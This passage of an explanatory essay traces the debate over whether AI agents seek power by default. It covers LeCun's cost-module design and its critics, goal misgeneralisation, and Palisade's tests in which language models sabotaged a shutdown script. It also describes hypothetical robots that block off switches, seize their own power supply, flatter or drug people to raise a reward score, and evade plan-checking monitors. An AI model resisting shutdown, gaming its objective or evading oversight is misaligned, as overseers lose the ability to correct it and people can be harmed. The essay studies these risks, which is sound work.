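In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, answers Gallow and Thorstad and tries to defend what he takes to be right in the original idea. He uses a more general model, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and may value the final outcomes in any way. He defines power in several ways and finds that power in each sense is, to some degree, a convergent instrumental goal. However, one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, and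 in those cases the result yields no prediction.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well in that position as in any other. So the argument is weakest for current machines and becomes stronger for the superintelligent machines that worried Russell and Bengio. Tarsney defends only this one premise. He says it is unclear whether training the tendency to seek power out of a machine will be hard, which is the point on which LeCun and Russell originally disagreed.

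### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Turner came to think that his theorems had a different weakness. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorems describe an agent that works out how to get the most reward. In practice, engineers use rewards during training to adjust a neural network, and the resulting network need not be trying to get reward.

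He recommended the work on retargetable decision-makers as more realistic because it doesn't assume that agents are optimal. It covers any process whose choices change when somebody changes a setting, such as the reward used in training. Thorstad quotes Turner and Tadepalli as speculating that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, most of which would lead the agents to seek power. He replied that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

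Small experiments had already shown that a trained system can end up with a goal its designers never rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

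The agent still jumped over the obstacles, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Until the test, both goals had produced the same behaviour. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skill in new situations but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Thorstad describes another of the experiments, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and neglected the chests.

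These cases differ from the bad objectives that Russell and LeCun had argued about. Thorstad also mentions a robot that was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick. It turned the red brick on end and let it fall. Its designer had chosen a poor reward, and a better one might have solved the problem. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent earned it by getting the coin. The mistake was in what the training levels had in common, so checking the reward function would not have revealed it.

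LeCun could answer that this is an ordinary engineering fault with an ordinary repair. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the error much rarer. But somebody has to know which features always go together in training before they can separate them, and in a system trained on a large part of the internet there may be a great many. (LeCun later proposed machines that plan with an explicit cost, which he thought would avoid the problem.)

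The CoinRun agent is now a historical example, a small network trained on only one game. Thorstad argues that language models are much less likely to go wrong in this way, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He tested GPT-4o with Russell's story of a machine that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everybody tumours to run more trials. GPT-4o refused the idea and gave sensible moral reasons.

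That is decent evidence that a modern system wouldn't misread an instruction as crudely as the machine in the story. It is weaker evidence of how the system would act if given a task and some tools, because a model can describe good conduct without following it. The earlier experiments on models trained to write insecure code or to cheat on programming problems are a better test. They aren't quite comparable to CoinRun, since the training in both cases rewarded something bad. But they show that a language model can know the right answer and still generalize from its training much further than its trainers intended.

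### Do language models resist being switched off?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a test similar to the coffee robot scenario. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how Palisade gave language models a series of simple maths problems on a computer where they could run commands. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the computer down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or it could tamper with the script.

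OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 prevented it in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the instructions caused the resistance to shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while it worked. The model seemed to be trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main job, and showed little sign of caring about its own survival. They then rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

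This supports LeCun on the remedy. One clear sentence, which works much like a safeguard term, stopped the behaviour in all three models, and nobody had to work out the whole of human values to write it. It also supports Russell's coffee argument about the cause, since Gemini's reason for staying on seems to have been an unfinished task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation refutes the idea that the models had a survival instinct, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, as is sometimes claimed.

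Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) then tested many more prompts and models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when instructed not to interfere with it. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs. Stronger and clearer instructions generally helped. However, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put their standing rules. Developers who put the instruction there might therefore have got less protection than they expected.

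The stakes in these tests were low. The models lost a few maths problems if they complied, and they could resist only by interfering with a script, so the results don't show what a more capable system would do to a person. The tests also used models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. On Turner's question of how likely a system is to learn to resist, the results ranged from 0 to 97%, and much of the difference came from the wording of the prompt.

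## LeCun's 2022 design and the objection to its cost module

In the 2019 thread, LeCun had called the argument about autonomous machines premature, because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for one. Less than three years later he published a design himself. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described a machine that would learn mostly by watching the world, as infants do, and would plan by imagining what its actions would lead to. He called the document a position paper and expected the work to take many years. (Bengio is among the people he thanked for comments.)

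Most of the paper is about prediction. LeCun asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn not to take a bend too fast. He answered that people already have a good model of how the world works. But a machine that can predict the results of its actions also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, and its safety depends largely on that part of the design.

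### One planning cycle

The world model predicts the state of the world after an action, and the actor proposes sequences of actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun called its energy and likened to discomfort. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total energy. A fourth module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hardwired and scores how bad a state is for the agent right now. The trainable critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow later. It can also stand for a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw. The total cost of a state *s* is the sum of the two, and each of them is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

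*C*(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC(*s*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>IC<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + … + *u*<sub>k</sub>IC<sub>k</sub>(*s*)

TC(*s*) = *v*<sub>1</sub>TC<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + … + *v*<sub>l</sub>TC<sub>l</sub>(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, so it can make the agent focus on different things at different times.

LeCun suggested intrinsic cost terms for pain, hunger (a low battery) and "instinctive fears" of things like extreme heat. Other terms would make the agent curious, or make it enjoy human company and praise and dislike human pain. Meta AI's own account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds a cost for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour.

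Suppose a household robot has to carry hot coffee from the kitchen to the living room. It can take the hallway, where a toddler is playing, or the longer route through the dining room. The first two terms below are intrinsic, and the third belongs to the critic. The numbers are invented, and each is a total for the whole trip.

| Term | Weight | Hallway | Dining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery use | 1 | 2 | 3 |
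| Pain to people | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coffee not yet delivered | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total cost** | | **10** | **8** |

LeCun's planning cycle has seven steps, which for this robot would go as follows:

1. The perception module turns the camera images into a description of the current state, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as going down the hallway.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, including a possible collision with the toddler.
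4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores, which gives 10.
5. The actor looks for a cheaper sequence, repeating the earlier steps as often as necessary, and finds the dining room route at 8.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions of that plan, then starts again from what it now sees.
7. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

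Control engineers have planned this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's main change was to have the machine learn its world model. He also wanted every module to be differentiable, which lets the actor calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost without having to try it.

### What an explicit objective is good for

LeCun had said in 2019 that AI systems no longer used their objective once trained. His new design would use its objective whenever it planned, which matters for some of the failures found since 2019. In one example of goal misgeneralisation, the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there in training. A planner with a cost term for its distance from the coin would go to wherever the coin was, if it could recognise a coin.

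Corrections would also take effect quickly. If the owner thinks the robot passes too close to the toddler, an engineer can raise the weight the cost module gives to people's pain, and the next plan will reflect the change. The engineer doesn't have to retrain a network, which might not change the robot's behavior in other rooms.

The objective is also separate from the machine's knowledge. However much the world model contains about burns, it only makes predictions. Engineers can read the cost to see what the machine is trying to do, and they could read its plans too. Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), a forum post from the month after the paper, suggested checking each plan for catastrophic states before the machine carries it out. Vendrov added that a powerful enough agent could learn to model such checks and evade them, but he thought the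 design gave the people checking a big advantage.

These advantages apply only when the machine plans, and LeCun didn't expect it to plan every action. The machine has one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. To get around this, it trains a policy module to copy the actions that planning has produced, and afterwards acts directly on what it perceives. LeCun called this fast mode Mode-1 and planning Mode-2. In Mode-1, the machine chooses actions without using the world model or the cost.

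So such a machine would gradually acquire skills that resemble the systems LeCun described in 2019. If the robot has made 500 trips down the hallway before the toddler learns to walk, raising the weight on pain won't change the habit until the robot plans the trip again. A designer could make it plan whenever people are nearby, but it would then be slower where it is supposed to be useful.

### Updatable or immutable?

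One of LeCun's main arguments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* was that people could correct a machine's objective. He wrote that "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". But in 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)".

LeCun had a good reason for making the intrinsic cost unmodifiable: he wanted to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. A machine that could rewrite its own intrinsic cost could eliminate its discomfort by scoring every state as pleasant. One that learned its basic drives from experience might unlearn those that protect people. But if the intrinsic cost can't be modified, nobody can correct it if it turns out to be flawed.

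The two positions are consistent if "external modifications" means tampering by outsiders and the manufacturer can still install a new intrinsic cost. Roman Leventov, who later proposed changes to the design, read immutability roughly this way, treating an immutable module as one that learns very slowly, at the pace of new engineering releases. On that reading, however, Bostrom's point about goals applies between releases. A machine that foresees an update will score the result by its present cost, and the formula gives it no reason to favor the update.

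If LeCun meant the word literally, corrections have to go through the critic. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes on the design, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. This resembles the trainable part of the objective that LeCun had wanted in 2019. But the 2022 paper trains the critic by reducing the difference between its prediction and the intrinsic cost that actually followed, so even a perfect critic will omit anything the intrinsic cost omits.

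If the vacuum robot that cleans at three in the morning has an intrinsic cost that covers only dirt and battery charge, its critic learns that cleaning at night leads to a clean floor and a low cost, however much the owner complains. The owner can teach it otherwise only if some hardwired term responds to people. With a term for praise, for example, the critic can learn that cleaning at night leads to less praise. The robot would then have a reason to stop, but an equally good reason to shut the bedroom door and keep cleaning.

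LeCun had compared training a machine's objective to educating a child, and his 2022 design is close to that. But he had also expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers could edit a machine's objective. If the intrinsic cost is immutable, engineers lose that advantage and have to work with the machine's instincts, as parents do with a child's.

The paper mentions another way to get human preferences into the critic. An agent could learn an objective by watching experts, through inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell had worked on. The critic might then learn that people like quiet at night even if the intrinsic cost doesn't include that preference. But LeCun gives the idea only a few lines and doesn't explain what should happen when the inferred objective conflicts with the hardwired one.

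The configurator raises the opposite problem, because it can weaken a term that is supposed to be permanent. In the coffee example, the weight on pain to people is 10. If the configurator lowers it below 6, the hallway becomes the route with the lower total cost, although the term itself hasn't changed. LeCun saw some danger here and suggested that the configurator should only adjust the weights of the intrinsic terms, because anything more complex might make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". This limit would still let the configurator disable a guardrail by lowering its weight.

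A designer could fix the guardrails' weights or set a minimum for each. But the rest of the configurator would still decide which subgoals the machine pursues. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals, so it is hard to say how much protection an immutable intrinsic cost would give.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

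Steven Byrnes replied to the paper in May 2023 with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which accepts more of the design than its title suggests. Byrnes also expected powerful AI to work somewhat like a brain, and he thought LeCun's plan might lead to kind and controllable machines if someone could work out what to put in the intrinsic cost. He spent most of his working time on that question and said it was very hard.

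He first objected to the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to worry that people might not recharge it. It could flatter them into recharging it or, better for its purposes, arrange to recharge itself without permission. Similarly, a robot with a cost for pain has a reason to control anything that might cause it pain, and a curious robot has a reason to avoid depending on people who might give it nothing interesting to do.

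This is instrumental convergence again, except that some of the drives are now built in. In 2015 LeCun saw no reason to give robots drives like the need for food, but in 2022 he proposed giving them a form of hunger based on battery level. He could reply that this drive would be weak and that other terms in the cost would outweigh it. How far a robot would go to get electricity does depend on how the terms are weighted, but LeCun's paper doesn't suggest any weights.

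Hunger and pain also don't necessarily give a robot a reason to resist being switched off. The cost module might score being off as free of both, which would make shutdown preferable to being hungry or in pain. Whether the robot resists depends on that score and on how much pleasure it expects if it stays on. Byrnes's argument about controlling the electricity supply requires only that the robot expect to be on and hungry later, not that it fear shutdown.

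Byrnes considered two simple fixes. The first was to remove the three terms, but a machine may need curiosity to learn anything, and even a useful goal like designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to gain resources. The second was to treat the machines well, since people also feel hunger and pain and can still be lovely colleagues. He answered that people also have other motives, such as kindness, and that a sociopath who is treated well may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

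### The labelled video frames

The design therefore needs something like kindness, which LeCun discusses only briefly. He says that "perceiving joy in nearby humans" could lower the cost and motivate empathy, and that the agent could find human pain unpleasant, but he doesn't explain how to compute either one. Byrnes had to guess at a method, and he invited LeCun to correct him if he was wrong.

In his version, engineers record video and audio from the robot while it moves more or less at random. They pay people to rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of these ratings, with a negative weight on pain. The engineers train a neural network to predict the score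 for any frame, freeze the network, and put it into the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagined a machine that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, leaving them so delirious that they keep thanking it for the drip. The frames might score 10 out of 10 for company, interaction, joy and praise, with no pain at all. He didn't claim that the machine would necessarily try to do this, and noted that he wasn't trying to get heroin himself, however good it might feel. But he saw no strong reason to expect the machine to avoid drugging people.

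He traced the danger to two separate generalisation problems. First, the network that scores the frames was trained on frames of a robot flailing around in ordinary rooms, but must now score scenes unlike any the raters saw. Second, the critic has to estimate the cost of untried plans from its record of past costs. Even if the network scored every frame correctly, the critic could still mispredict where a new plan would lead.

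Both problems are worse than ordinary errors because the machine searches for low costs and may find the places where the estimates are wrong. Byrnes illustrates the first problem with a machine that enjoys films of happy people. It starts making its own and discovers that the network gives certain strange textures an absurdly good score. It then has a reason to watch them on a loop and to stop anyone from turning them off.

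For the second problem, suppose the critic judges 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly and wrongly rates the remaining one as excellent. A machine that compares 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. A machine that compares 10,000 will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because it picks the plan with the best score. The same critic would be adequate for a weak planner but dangerous for a strong one. Bengio had given LeCun a similar warning about learned critics in 2019.

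A cautious designer could add a penalty for unfamiliar situations. LeCun's paper already allows for a planner that minimises both the average cost and its uncertainty about the cost. Byrnes thought this approach might have some merit, but that the obvious versions would severely limit a machine's ability to learn or invent. That drawback is serious for a machine meant to do original science, but matters much less for a robot that carries coffee. LeCun's design may therefore be quite safe for modest jobs.

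One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's internal description of the scene, from the perception module and the world model, rather than raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the first problem less bad but said it would make the rating harder. If someone feels physically well but is otherwise miserable, the right score may depend on which of these the machine is representing at that moment, and raters can't easily tell that from a long list of numbers.

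He also noticed that the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Suppose the tenth number in the description represents human pain when the engineers install the cost. After another year of learning, the fortieth number might represent pain instead, but the hardwired cost would still depend on the tenth. Leventov answered that the world model could learn more slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, so that people and the other modules could keep up. But LeCun wanted to build a machine that learns to drive as fast as a teenager.

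### Cars, controllers and rockets

Ten months before Byrnes's post, Vendrov had compared making LeCun's machine safe to making self-driving cars safe. Engineers can understand a car's components and debug each one separately. But they also need backup systems and a huge amount of testing, because the components interact with each other and with every kind of road. Vendrov thought the same would be true of LeCun's machine, and he expected much of the work to be simulation and deliberate attempts to make it fail.

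LeCun took a similar view in a tweet that one of Vendrov's readers quotes, writing that nobody simply solves safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because reliability comes from continual refinement. But Vendrov's comparison weakens the case for inspecting the objective. If safety depends mostly on how the parts interact, an engineer can read every term of the cost and still not know what the machine will do. Vendrov also doubted that the modules would keep to their separate roles. If engineers trained them together, the world model or the configurator might learn to steer behaviour in ways that don't appear in the cost.

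Vendrov also expected the testing to be expensive. His rule of thumb was that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.999% would multiply the cost by a thousand, and perhaps by more for very capable machines. Everyone who deployed such a machine would have to pay this cost. In a comment on the post, Byrnes wrote that he thought Vendrov was too pessimistic about designing safety in from the start, because people choose the machine's drives and training environment. Byrnes cared most about whether the machine would be trying to cause harm in the first place.

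Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes repairing the design with an extra module called the Altruism Controller. (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for a world model that predicts at several levels of detail.) The controller tracks how much the social terms and the self-interested terms usually contribute to the machine's plans. A robot looking for a knife in a kitchen cupboard will mostly be saving power and gathering information, but its plan for the whole day should mostly aim to keep people happy. If power or resources play an unusually large part in a plan, the controller makes the machine reconsider it.

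This might catch a robot that plots to secure its own electricity. It wouldn't obviously catch the one with the heroin, because nearly all of that plan's appeal comes from the social terms. For errors of this kind, Leventov separately suggested giving the critic many more components, each trained to judge plans by the standards of a discipline such as ethics, psychology or the philosophy of science. He wasn't sure that a network could learn such standards from examples. He also acknowledged that people disagree about them, that the work would have to be on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it.

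Byrnes replied that he couldn't picture the program, and that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered and disagreement weren't a problem. Leventov answered with another post, proposing to train the machine on a language model's outputs. That would deal with the crudest mistakes, since a good language model wouldn't describe people on a heroin drip as flourishing. But the machine's own search would still choose the inputs to a fixed judge, whether that judge had learned from video frames or from books.

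LeCun's best defence may be that he never claimed to have worked out the details. According to ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said of the paper that "we need to build rockets" and that he could give only the basic principles. Every other module in the design is just as sketchy, so it seems unfair to demand finished code for the cost module. Human brains also produce kind behaviour at times, which suggests that a solution exists.

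Byrnes anticipated this defence and rejected it. He asked readers to imagine a plan to breed a new intelligent species that included a few vague sentences about how to make the species care for humans. If a close look showed that those sentences would probably produce a species of clever sociopaths, he wrote, people should stop the rest of the project until they had fixed that problem. He thought human kindness was decent evidence, but not proof, that the problem has a solution. For all he knew, a brain might need to grow up in a human body, among people and at human speed, to turn out kind.

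He also argued that if the cost module takes decades to get right and the other modules take less time, somebody could have a working recipe for callous machines well before anyone has one for friendly machines. This argument is persuasive if the rest of the design works, and LeCun was betting that it would. LeCun's list of open problems makes the imbalance worse, because it covers the world model, the actor, the memory and the configurator, but not what the intrinsic cost should contain.

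LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly. Dawid and LeCun's notes, dated a month after Byrnes's post, describe the cost module much as before. A later forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, claims that he hasn't responded to any criticism of the plan, but it is unreliable. It quotes him as saying that the cost is an unknown function, when he was describing ordinary reinforcement learning to contrast it with his own design. LeCun later gave lists of the guardrails he had in mind.

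### Robots built since

Engineers have since built parts of the design, but apparently not the cost module as LeCun described it. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it could then plan movements for real robot arms without any reward or task-specific training.

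The cost in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is much simpler than the one in the 2022 paper. The robot gets a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the right place, and looks for the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub> that minimise

*E* = ‖*P*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>) − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>

*P* is the world model's description of the scene it expects after those actions, and *z*<sub>g</sub> is its description of the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two descriptions. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, as in LeCun's cycle.

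This tests the world model and the planning, and both worked well enough to move real objects. But the formula has no intrinsic terms, so it can't show whether hunger would make a robot greedy, or whether a learned score for joy stays accurate when a planner searches for actions that raise it. The formula also scores only the final scene, so if the coffee robot used it, bumping into the toddler on the way would add nothing to the cost unless it changed how the living room looked at the end.

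Other researchers have added safety limits to such planners. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) freezes a world model of the same family and trains additional networks to infer from its predictions how the robot will move and which areas are unsafe. Freezing the world model avoids the problem Byrnes had noticed with combining a fixed cost and a changing world model, but it also stops the model from learning. The paper warns that near the edge of an unsafe area, a slightly optimistic prediction can make a dangerous manoeuvre look acceptable.

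*JEPA-Shield* measures how large the prediction errors tend to be and allows for them. In a simple version, if predicted distances were at most 5 centimetres too large in 95 out of 100 test runs, the robot keeps an extra 5 centimetres away from everything. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the robot will respect the limits with a certain probability. One assumption is, roughly, that new situations resemble those used to measure the errors. That is reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles in a familiar building, but Byrnes was worried about machines that look for situations unlike any that came before.

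These limits also work differently from terms in a sum. In the coffee example, the robot chooses the dining room while the weight on undelivered coffee is 1. If somebody's hurry raises that weight above 2, the hallway has the lower total cost and the robot accepts the risk to the toddler. A strict limit on predicted pain would rule out the hallway however urgent the coffee was. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), another survey, recommends keeping rewards, safety costs and limits separate for planners of this kind. It notes that planning by average cost remains vulnerable to rare disasters and to a badly specified cost, while stricter methods need reliable estimates of uncertainty.

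*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the results of a language model's actions. Relying more heavily on the predictions didn't steadily improve safety. The guardrails helped some models in some environments, but they could also stop an agent from finishing its task, and they took much more computing power to run.

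## The exchanges of 2023 and the Munk Debate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and an argument that had mostly taken place in comment threads gained a large audience. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, and LeCun spent much of the spring explaining why he had not.

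### The proposed pause

LeCun set out his objections in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. He said the letter smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products, as they regulate drugs and aeroplanes, but not research, because research might show how to make the products safer. Ng added that if human-level AI was 50 years away, a six-month pause now would achieve little.

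LeCun also summarized his whole position for Ng. He said future systems would not follow ChatGPT's blueprint, so the remaining problem was to design objectives for them that match human values. He thought it very improbable that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be "not smart enough to design good objectives" for it.

That would follow if building the machine and choosing its objective took the same knowledge, but with language models they don't. In an interview that June for the Canadian outlet The Hub, Bengio told Rudyard Griffiths that the advances that had changed his mind came from more data and computing power, not from new science. A company can make a network more capable this way without learning anything new about what objective the network will learn. OpenAI's engineers were clever enough to build GPT-4o, but they still gave it a reward that taught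 it to flatter people. LeCun answered that he planned a different kind of machine, with an objective that engineers would write themselves, so his argument depends on how good that design is.

Ng thought it implausible that an AI would escape human control in the coming decades or even centuries, because it would have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. He contrasted AI with the virus research that led biologists to agree on containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. He said a government can make a company shut down its servers but can't shut off a pathogen that has escaped.

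This is a good reason to think AI is easier to contain than a virus as long as a few companies run all of it, but it doesn't apply to a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, anybody can download. Meta had started giving such models away, and LeCun strongly supported this. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he said that open models had been available for several years without being used on a massive scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing pathogens. He may well have been right about the models of the time. But an order to shut down Meta's servers would leave the copies on other people's computers running, so the remedy Ng was counting on doesn't work once a model has been openly released.

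### Yudkowsky and the corporations

In late April, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who thought a superintelligent machine would very probably kill everyone. LeCun repeated his 2019 argument that people already know how to align superhuman entities, because they use corporate law to align companies.

Yudkowsky doubted that companies are superhuman in the way that matters. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. He conceded that a crowd of employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear. But Garry Kasparov once beat the rest of the world in a game of chess, even though four grandmasters led the other side. If people combine their thinking so poorly, the law's success with companies is weak evidence that it would succeed with a machine that thinks better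 than any of them.

One reader of the exchange objected that most economic work is more like the battle than the chess game. Ten thousand people can build far more cars than one person, because they can do many things at once. That seems right, and it explains why companies are so powerful. However, Russell's loophole principle is about finding a way around a rule, and a company isn't much better at that than its cleverest lawyer. LeCun's comparison therefore describes the power of a superintelligent machine better than its ingenuity. The law has also had mixed success with companies, as Russell's example of the oil companies had shown in 2019.

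LeCun then accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that was hurting people. Yudkowsky answered that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook, which he said had contributed to many cases of teenage depression, though he added that this couldn't excuse anything he himself had done. LeCun has continued to make similar complaints. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that warnings about job losses are making high school students depressed. Neither man's charge helps to settle whether the machines would be dangerous, since a warning can be depressing and still be correct.

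### Turbojets in 1920

On 27 April, LeCun answered Tegmark publicly. He accepted that alignment was a real problem but said it would be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed". This was slightly more cautious than his position in 2019, when he had called the behaviours that worried Russell easy to avoid with simple terms.

He also compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI now to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920, a comparison he would use all year. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, preserves the longer passage. He argued that engineers would make AI safe as they had made cars and aeroplanes safe, by refining it repeatedly. A slight mistake might hurt some people along the way but would not wipe out humanity. He didn't claim it would be easy, but he thought calling the problem unsolvable was "at the very least, extremely premature".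 Until somebody had a half-credible design, he wrote, people were discussing the sex of angels, a phrase he had used with Russell four years earlier. He thought the worst outcome was that nobody would find a way to make such machines safe and so nobody would deploy them.

The comparison is partly sound. Nobody in 1920 could have worked out how a turbine blade would fail, because nobody had designed the blade. Much of the detailed work on AI safety also depends on knowing how the system works. The fixes for a language model that has learned to cheat, for instance, involve changing its training data or prompts, and no one could have devised them before such models existed.

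But people could have known in 1920 that passengers would die if an aircraft fell from a great height, whatever kept it in the air. Russell's claim about fixed objectives is meant to be general in the same way. LeCun's own view that alignment will be manageable also requires some general knowledge about machines that don't exist yet, so if it is too early to predict that they will be dangerous, his view is premature too.

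He ran into this difficulty in his own interview with Griffiths. He began by saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. Later he said he had a potential solution, but his team hadn't built it, "so we don't know if it works". A few sentences later, he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution. An untested solution is a good reason to do more research, but hardly a reason to be unworried.

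Bengio drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. He told Griffiths that he didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, but would be worried even if it were 20 years away. The world had done little about climate change for decades, he said, so people should start now whether they had three years or thirty.

### How much warning will there be?

LeCun thought it was safe to wait because he expected plenty of warning. He wrote that a "hard takeoff", in which a machine very quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was utterly impossible. He told Griffiths that engineers would start with systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox with the ability to turn them off, and make them smarter step by step.

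One commenter on the Yudkowsky exchange thought that LeCun and his critics really disagreed about how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it couldn't make its AI safe. The commenter agreed that the most sudden takeoffs were very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff over months at more than 10%.

LeCun told TIME that people like Yudkowsky imagined somebody switching on an untested superintelligence. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it and hoping that it wouldn't blow up. He said that would be stupid and no one would do it. TIME pointed out in an editor's note that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. People could learn from those deaths because each crash killed only those on board or nearby. Investigators could examine the wreckage,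 and airlines could ground other aircraft of the same type.

Learning by trial and error also requires that the faults of a weak machine resemble those of a strong one. The coffee robot, for example, does slightly better if it can block its off switch. Suppose an engineer tests an early model that has no arm and carries the coffee on a tray. It can't block the switch, so it passes a thousand tests. She then fits an arm so that it can open doors, and the robot blocks the switch on its first trip, even though its objective hasn't changed. The earlier tests gave her no evidence of what the robot would do with an arm.

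She could have found the problem safely by putting a dummy switch where the early model could reach it. Palisade's shutdown tests in 2025 worked in a similar way. They gave the kind of early, harmless warning that LeCun had predicted, which supports his position. That support would be weaker if more capable models learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

Somebody also has to act on the warning, and LeCun was confident that people would. He reminded Griffiths that in the 1950s engineers had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and that the American government had paid for a large rocket project called Orion. They gave these projects up because having nuclear material going around everywhere was too dangerous.

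Tegmark told Griffiths that thinkers had for years advised developers not to connect powerful systems to the internet, teach them to code or teach them to manipulate people. Companies had by then done all three, which he blamed on commercial pressure. LeCun could answer that nothing terrible had followed, so perhaps the advice was too strict. Orion never had paying customers, whereas a company that already earns billions from a product has much more to lose by withdrawing it.

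### Dogs, cats and language models

The argument that it is too early to judge applies only until somebody has a credible design. In 2023 LeCun said that no design came close to a dog's intelligence. *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’* (Ha, 2024) quotes a tweet in which he asked for "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling superintelligence.

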